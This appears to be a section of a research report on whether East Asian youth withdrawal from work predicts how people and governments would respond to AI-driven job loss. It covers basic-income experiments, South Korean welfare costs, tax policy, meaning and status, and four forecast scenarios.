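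A government's targets are a better guide to its motives than the tone of its policies. Japan's 2019 plan cited the economy's future need for workers, and the government measured success by the number of regular employees, so it was trying to mobilize people for work despite its reputation for acceptance. South Korea spends far more on hiring than on addressing seclusion. Chinese officials judge their campaigns by the state of the internet, so a campaign can succeed by their measure even if nobody returns to work.

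The evidence so far does not show that any government program substantially reduced withdrawal. Japan's ice-age generation did move into better jobs, but the country's labor shortage probably contributed more than the program did. The Chinese campaigns hid some of the talk about withdrawal and may have had no other effect.

Even if they had a program that worked, the more sympathetic governments would have limited capacity to deliver it. Paying South Korea's allowance for low-income recluses to all 540,000 isolated young adults would cost 4.2 trillion won a year, over one and a half times the whole youth employment budget. The country could afford that, since it is under 0.2% of national income. Finding the staff would be harder, because someone has to persuade each recluse to open the door.

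## Models and scenarios: what carries over to an economy with advanced AI

South Korea and Japan have struggled to help the few percent of their young people who withdrew while nearly everyone else kept working. Advanced AI could leave far more people without work, or with work that hardly rewards effort. Using East Asia to forecast that future assumes that young people there withdraw partly because hiring is weak and effort brings little reward, that advanced AI would create both conditions, and that people would respond to them in similar ways. Because the forecast needs all three assumptions, it is less certain than any one of them. If each independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about a third.

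### Three claims behind the comparison

Seclusion often begins at school or with illness, which weakens the claim about causes. The critics are mostly right about seclusion, so even a very large economic shock gives little reason to predict millions of new recluses. But the claim only has to be partly true. The Japanese studies of scarring and the South Korean surveys of resting people support it for people who are out of work. For people who limit their effort at work, the evidence is mainly about attitudes.

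Economists doubt that AI will cause a collapse in work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (March 2026), the average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI, yet expected the main economic trends to continue. Rapid progress meant that AI systems would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, the economists expected US unemployment to be 6% in 2050, with 55% of adults working or looking for work, down from 62.6% in 2025 (Wladawsky-Berger 2026). The range of uncertainty around the 55% was wide, from 45.5% to 61%. Under slow progress they expected 59.2%, according to the trade magazine HCAMag, so rapid progress removes only about four more adults in every hundred from the labor force. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, which makes the rapid scenario more likely but does not change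 what the economists expected to happen in it.

In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, the economist Ioana Marinescu doubts that most jobs will vanish in the medium run, because machines cannot yet do in-person physical work cheaply. She expects many workers to move from intellectual to physical jobs, with long spells of unemployment and lower pay on the way.

That would be enough to make East Asia relevant. Young South Koreans withdrew from work when unemployment was 2 or 3%, because the openings were in places where they did not want to work. A 6% unemployment rate could hide the same kind of withdrawal in the United States. The return to effort could also fall while jobs remain plentiful, if a beginner using AI can match someone with ten years of training.

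Past responses to similar pressures have varied too much, even within East Asia, to assume that people would respond alike. These pressures formed the background to mass protests in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and to some crime in the United States and Britain. Still, people in all these places chose from a fairly short list of responses: they competed harder, lived off their families, did less at work, protested or broke the law. Their choice depended on things a forecaster can look for, such as family money, contact with other aggrieved people, and a government decision that a crowd could hope to stop. The list is a better guide to an economy with advanced AI than the share of young people currently out of work or secluded in Japan and South Korea, which is 2 to 5%.

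### From a small minority to a large one

People who withdraw from work today live among a majority who work. If a third of adults had no job, the norm effect would probably make each of them less unhappy and give them less reason to return to work, though economists have not observed the effect on that scale.

The politics would also change if many more people were out of work. Seclusion is hidden, but residents notice when three offices in their town close within a year. Small, hidden groups have been politically quiet, but the East German marches of 1989 suggest that large, visible groups may not be.

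Parents now support most young people who withdraw from work, so support ends at different times in different households. Under broad job loss, the state would have to pay. That would let more people withdraw, including the children of poor families, but all recipients would depend on one budget. A cut would hit them all on the same day, and they would know who was responsible. After France's government proposed raising the pension age by two years, 1.28 million people marched on March 7, 2023, by the interior ministry's count. State support therefore makes calm more likely while payments keep up with prices, but makes sudden mass protest more likely when they don't.

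### What a thousand dollars a month did

An unconditional payment raises the value of life without striving, the outside option in the effort model, without changing the job market. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) measured how many people stop working when they receive such a payment. Two nonprofit organizations gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income Americans aged 21 to 40, chosen at random from 3,000 participants. The other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average participant's household income by about 40%.

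Recipients were about 4 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to be working or looking for work, and they worked one to two fewer hours a week. Their partners cut back by a similar amount. For each dollar received, the household earned about 29 cents less from other sources. Most of the freed time went to leisure. Recipients who were out of work stayed out 0.8 months longer, on top of an average of 7.8 months, and did not find better jobs.

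The experiment's most important result for forecasts of a supported society may be that recipients felt better than the comparison group in the first year but not in the second or third, although the payments continued.

CBPP, a Washington research group that campaigns for stronger income support, reports in *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* that recipients in their twenties worked 1.84 hours a week less and spent 1.08 hours more in higher education, while those aged 30 to 40 showed no detectable effect on employment. Splitting a sample by age makes a chance pattern more likely, as the group concedes. But American experiments in the 1970s also found young people moving from work to school, and in 2026 many young South Koreans seem to have moved from resting to studying. People in their twenties who can afford not to work often seem to use the time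 to compete for something better.

Four people in a hundred is a small response, but it probably underestimates the response to a permanent, universal income. The participants knew that the payments would stop after three years, so quitting for good would have been rash. The money was also too little to replace most salaries, and their friends and neighbors were still going to work, so norms around work could not shift.

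Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India about a much larger payment. The survey did not cover East Asia. A majority said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, while 20% said they would stay even for 120% of it. Respondents did not have to act on their answers, and lottery winners, who can afford to quit, mostly cut their work only modestly. The share who would stop working on full, permanent pay lies somewhere between the experiment's 4% and the survey's majority, a range too wide to plan a budget around.

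### What support would cost

South Korea publishes the figures needed for a rough estimate. Its basic welfare payment, the livelihood benefit, will give a person living alone up to about 875,000 won a month in 2027 (신, 2026, *복지부, 생계급여 기준 2030년까지 35%로…자동차·부양의무자 기준 '완화'*). That is 32% of the standard median income for a one-person household, which is 2.74 million won (Seoul Shinmun, 2026, *내년 중위소득 기준 ‘692만원’… 복지 그물망 확대*). The lowest unemployment benefit can represent a more generous payment. It is 1.98 million won a month in 2026, according to Financial News' *Even if you receive the least* (2025).

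About nine million South Koreans are aged 20 to 34, and about 33 million are aged 20 to 64. The table gives the yearly cost of paying some of them directly. The percentages are shares of the 2026 national budget, which is 727.9 trillion won according to Wello Data Lab's *2026 정부 예산 리포트* (2026).

| Who receives it | People | At 875,000 won a month | At 1.98 million won a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of ages 20–34 | 450,000 | 4.7 trillion won (0.6%) | 10.7 trillion won (1.5%) |
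| 30% of ages 20–34 | 2.7 million | 28 trillion won (4%) | 64 trillion won (9%) |
| 30% of ages 20–64 | 9.9 million | 104 trillion won (14%) | 235 trillion won (32%) |

South Korea could support 5% of its young people without much trouble. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that 1.39 million households received the livelihood benefit in February 2026, so adding that 5%, or 450,000 recipients, would enlarge the program by about a third. Most of them do not receive it now because officials count the income of the whole household, so a 27-year-old living with working parents rarely qualifies. Supporting 30% would nearly triple the program. If people in their forties and fifties lost their jobs as well, even this meager payment would take a seventh of the national budget.

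The cost to each remaining worker rises faster than the number of recipients, because each person who withdraws adds a recipient and removes a taxpayer. With 5 people in 100 withdrawn and 95 working, each worker would have to contribute about 550,000 won a year to fund the basic payment. With 30 withdrawn and 70 working, the contribution would be 4.5 million won, about eight times as much. A system that can easily support a small minority can therefore fail if many more people withdraw.

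These sums leave out the work that withdrawn people might have done. Human Resources Online's *The economic toll of ‘resting’ South Korean youths* describes an estimate by Lee Mi-sook, a professor at Changwon National University, that resting people in their twenties cost the economy 44.5 trillion won between 2019 and 2023, or about 9 trillion a year. Lee assumed that each could have earned roughly 80% of a typical young worker's pay. If AI did that work instead, the cost of lost output would shrink toward zero while the bill for support stayed the same.

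### Who could pay when wages shrink

The money would then have to come from the owners or customers of the machines. At present, about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026).

Suppose that of every 100 units of national income, 60 go to labor and are taxed at 35%, and 40 go to capital and are taxed at 20%. The government collects 21 + 8 = 29 units. If automation moves five units from labor to capital, the government collects 28.25. If automation also makes the economy 12% larger, revenue rises to about 31.6 units, although the government's share of national income is still lower than before, at 28.25% instead of 29%.

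*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how automation would affect public budgets in the European Union, using actual tax rates. In the main scenario, automation raises output by 12%. The budget deficit grows by nearly 1% of GDP if public services expand as fast as people want, and shrinks by 1.5% if the government holds services at their old level. A country could therefore afford its existing commitments but would struggle to expand them as fast as people expect. The model assumes that every worker finds a job and that benefits stay a constant share of GDP, so it leaves out the added cost of mass unemployment.

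Who owns the capital matters as much as growth. When foreigners own the extra capital in the model, public finances worsen even if services stand still, because profits paid abroad escape the consumption tax and often the capital tax too. South Korea and Taiwan would earn some of AI's profits through their chipmakers. A country that rents its AI from American or Chinese companies would find it much harder to fund a basic income.

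Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting taxes from wages to consumption, including the AI services people buy, while leaving data centers and robots untaxed to avoid discouraging investment. Whether consumption taxes fall hardest on the poor, who spend most of what they earn, as critics object, depends on how the government uses the revenue. If one person spends 10 million won a year and another spends 90 million, a 10% tax collects 1 million from the first and 9 million from the second. Paying 5 million back to each leaves the poorer person 4 million won ahead. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in which the tax pays for a basic income. In both analyses, consumption taxes would fall short if AI systems one day used much of the economy's output themselves, for instance to build more data centers. Governments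 would then have to tax capital directly.

In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), Trelysa Long calls fears of a falling labor share overstated and warns governments against changing their taxes on the assumption that wages will decline. A public fund that owns shares in AI companies, which Korinek and Lockwood also suggest, would be a sensible response to this disagreement, because it would earn a modest return if Long is right and grow as wages shrink if Long is wrong.

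### Income, meaning and status

If somebody does pay to support them, people who don't work might live much better than Japan's recluses or China's full-time children do now. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson considers life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks. She finds that richer people and richer countries are more satisfied with life, with no clear point at which more income stops helping. Satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so doubling an income of $20,000 adds about as much satisfaction as doubling one of $200,000, at a tenth of the cost. Abundance should make withdrawal from work less painful than it is in East Asia today, provided that the gains reach people at the bottom.

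A sense of meaning does not follow income in the same way. In a survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely to say that their life had an important purpose, though the difference disappears after accounting for religion. In Japanese government surveys, *ikigai*, or a reason for living, rises only slightly with income and is more closely tied to volunteering and community life. This fits the findings from Seoul, where lack of company seemed to do more harm than staying at home. It also suggests that a government could pay everyone generously and still leave many people without a purpose.

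Stevenson's best precedent for losing work without losing income is the mid-century American housewife. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners removed much of the labor from housework, but at first standards rose instead of hours falling, and in 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on it. As the work became less necessary, many women felt it was pointless. They found new roles in education, civic life and, above all, paid jobs, and the share of women in the labor force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. AI might take away the paid work that was their main alternative.

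Marinescu agrees that replacing the income from jobs is easier than replacing the meaning. She would change social norms so that people without jobs are not seen as failures, and look for a way to encourage worthwhile activity as wages now encourage work. Unemployed Germans became happier when they moved to a pension, which suggests that being called retired rather than unemployed matters. If people stopped expecting one another to work, forecasts based on young South Koreans who are ashamed of not working would be too gloomy. Norms may change slowly, though. Women's satisfaction fell for decades while their incomes and opportunities improved, which Marinescu attributes to new expectations of succeeding at both career and family.

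Jacobs's survey offers a guess at who would cope. It sorts workers by what they mainly value in their job.

| What they value | Share of workers | What they would mostly do on a guaranteed income |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and learning | 33% | Volunteer or care for others (57%) |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | Leisure or travel (79%) |
| Company | 23% | Volunteer or care for others (51%) |
| Recognition and prestige | 17% | Start a business or find other work (55%) |

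The mix was similar at every level of income, so the loss of meaning would not affect only professionals. People's guesses about how they would use free time deserve some doubt, because in the cash experiment the extra time went mostly to leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare or self-improvement.

The people who value prestige were willing to give up their current job for the least money, a median of 60% of their salary, and then went on competing elsewhere. Status is relative, so abundance can't supply enough of it. If AI did most work, people could still compete for the remaining human posts, political office, followers or homes in the best places. The economists surveyed for the rapid scenario expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of wealth in 2050, up from 71%, so the prizes would be larger. Continued competition makes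 mass withdrawal less likely and involution more likely. Such an economy would more plausibly resemble South Korea, where 24 people apply for every junior civil service post, than a village of contented people who lie flat.

Payments may not prevent political discontent either. Jacobs found that workers who expected AI to harm their industry were more likely to think the political system was rigged, and that the increase was largest among people who valued their work for more than the pay. The survey can't show whether the fear causes the distrust, but its results are consistent with the European studies in which workers who felt they were losing status turned to right-wing populists while they still had jobs.

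### Shrinking workforces and China's calm

East Asia is also an unusual case because it is running short of workers. *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* (Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang, 2026) describes how governments in South Korea, Japan, China, Taiwan and Singapore treat AI as a way to fill gaps in the workforce. South Korea's population aged 15 to 29 is shrinking by about 2% a year. If that continued for a decade, employers could cut youth jobs by 18% without lowering the share of young people who work. In a country with a growing youth population, the same cut would lower that share. Calm in East Asia may therefore be weak evidence that Britain or the United States would stay calm, and weaker evidence still for India.

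A shrinking workforce helps only if people accept the jobs that are left. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang point out that it does not help the tax base either, because AI does not pay income tax in place of the workers who retire.

People in China show little alarm about AI and jobs, even though youth unemployment is high. *notes on AI, labor, and China* (jasmi.news), by the technology writer Jasmine Sun, who travelled there in 2026, offers four reasons. First, competition for jobs was fierce before AI arrived. A 24-year-old cousin scoffed at American graduates' fears and told Sun that there are "too many people." Second, office workers assume that AI is here to stay and try to master it before their peers do. Third, labor is cheap, so replacing someone who earns 3,000 yuan a month may not pay. Fourth, the state seems more willing to protect jobs. An aunt at a state-owned company said that two people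 could now do the work of three, but she did not expect layoffs.

Sun's evidence is limited to conversations with relatives, technology workers and a few others, and to online comments that censors had left up. Still, the reasons Sun reports suggest that the calm does not come from successful adaptation to automation. Cheap labor protects workers only until AI costs even less, and mastering AI to outdo one's classmates continues the competition known as involution. Sun found that few young people were lying flat, while many more were delivering meals or looking after the elderly. As in South Korea, most seem to compete or settle for less before they give up.

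### Speed

Slow automation would probably look like Japan's employment ice age, with fewer openings each year while parents kept earning. If South Korea lost 18% of its youth jobs in two years instead of ten, the population would have no time to shrink, and automation that fast would probably take the parents' jobs too. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang think AI could displace workers in some occupations within months.

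A fast transition therefore makes the East Asian pattern of family-funded withdrawal less likely, and anger more likely, because people compare their lives with last year's. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reviews studies of workers exposed to earlier automation. In Germany, exposure to industrial robots worsened workers' mental health, partly because they feared losing their jobs. An American study linked automation to deaths from suicide and drug overdoses, and found suggestive evidence that generous unemployment insurance reduced the effect. This gives some reason to expect money to prevent the worst outcomes even if it does not supply meaning.

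A slow transition can also cause unrest. Stevenson notes that for much of the period from 1760 to 1840, British output per head grew while wages barely moved. A typical person born at the start would have finished working before the gains arrived. Workers formed movements against machines and for the vote, and Parliament began to limit child labor in factories. The lack of shared gains led to repeated unrest, but Britain's system of government survived.

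### States that no longer need workers

All of this assumes that governments would want to support people whose labor is no longer needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they might not. States have depended on their citizens for taxes, labor and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and give them rights. The paper cites South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments needed educated workers and the countries became democracies about two generations later. If AI supplied the revenue, did the administrative work and staffed the security forces, rulers would lose that reason. Protest would also lose force, because strikes matter only when someone needs the strikers' work, and machines might not refuse an order to fire on a crowd as soldiers can.

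Their closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil sales instead of taxing its people. Gulf governments give citizens well-paid jobs and generous services but little say in how they are ruled. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for the two Gulf states. Norway is also rich in oil but remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found any. The oil states suggest that rulers who don't need taxpayers can govern without their consent, and that the institutions in place when the money arrives make a large difference.

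Pensioners are a harder case for the disempowerment argument. Most do no paid work and will never be soldiers, yet Japan and South Korea spend heavily on them, partly because they vote far more than the young do. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners have paid into the system, and that workers support them because they expect to grow old themselves. People who had never worked would have neither claim. They would still have the vote, but joblessness early in life tends to lower interest in politics for years. If they withdrew from politics too, they would give up the only influence they had left, and this could happen without any unrest.

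*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues instead that people whom AI displaces or excludes could organize against those who profit from it. It sees today's protests over AI as early practice for this, but accepts that they are still too small to slow the technology. The record in East Asia and Europe suggests that displaced people are unlikely to start such a movement. Students and people who fear losing their jobs are more likely to, so the movement would have to form before most of those workers lost their jobs.

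The political regime matters most here. People who lose work can still vote a government out in a democracy but not in China, where censorship also hides the complaints that would give early warning. The Communist Party sees mass joblessness as a threat to its rule, which gives it a reason to create jobs. That reason would weaken if AI made surveillance and policing good enough.

### Four cases

The forecast depends on whether jobs disappear at the bottom or everywhere, whether anyone pays the people without jobs, and whether the remaining jobs reward effort. No case in the table has high confidence. Medium confidence means several kinds of evidence point the same way under fairly similar conditions. Low confidence means the forecast rests on a model, small experiments or people's guesses about themselves.

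| Case | Expected response | Confidence | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level squeeze: employers hire few beginners, older workers keep their jobs | Longer study and exam preparation, more insecure work, and a modest rise in people out of work and not looking. Little change in seclusion. Resentment mainly among those still competing | Medium for work, low for politics | Fewer young people among new hires; more applicants per secure post; more people whose last job ended over a year ago; parents paying for longer |
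| Broad job loss with generous support | Most people keep busy with study, care, leisure or new contests for status, and some drift into isolation. Calm while payments keep pace with prices, and mass protest if governments cut them | Low | People in their thirties and forties leaving work by choice; changes in loneliness and volunteering; elections fought over the size of payments |
| Broad job loss without generous support | Family support fails within a few years. More despair, crime and radical voting, with protests led by people who still have jobs or classes to lose. Severe unrest is possible, but its timing is unpredictable | Medium for hardship, low for unrest | Parents and children losing work together; falling household savings; more suicides and overdoses; strikes over pay and dismissals |
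| Jobs remain but do not reward effort | People do the minimum at work, leave demanding courses and put their energy elsewhere. Low unemployment, little unrest, and continued fierce competition where a few large prizes survive | Low | Shrinking pay gap between experts and beginners; falling enrollment in difficult subjects; fewer hours among people with secure jobs |
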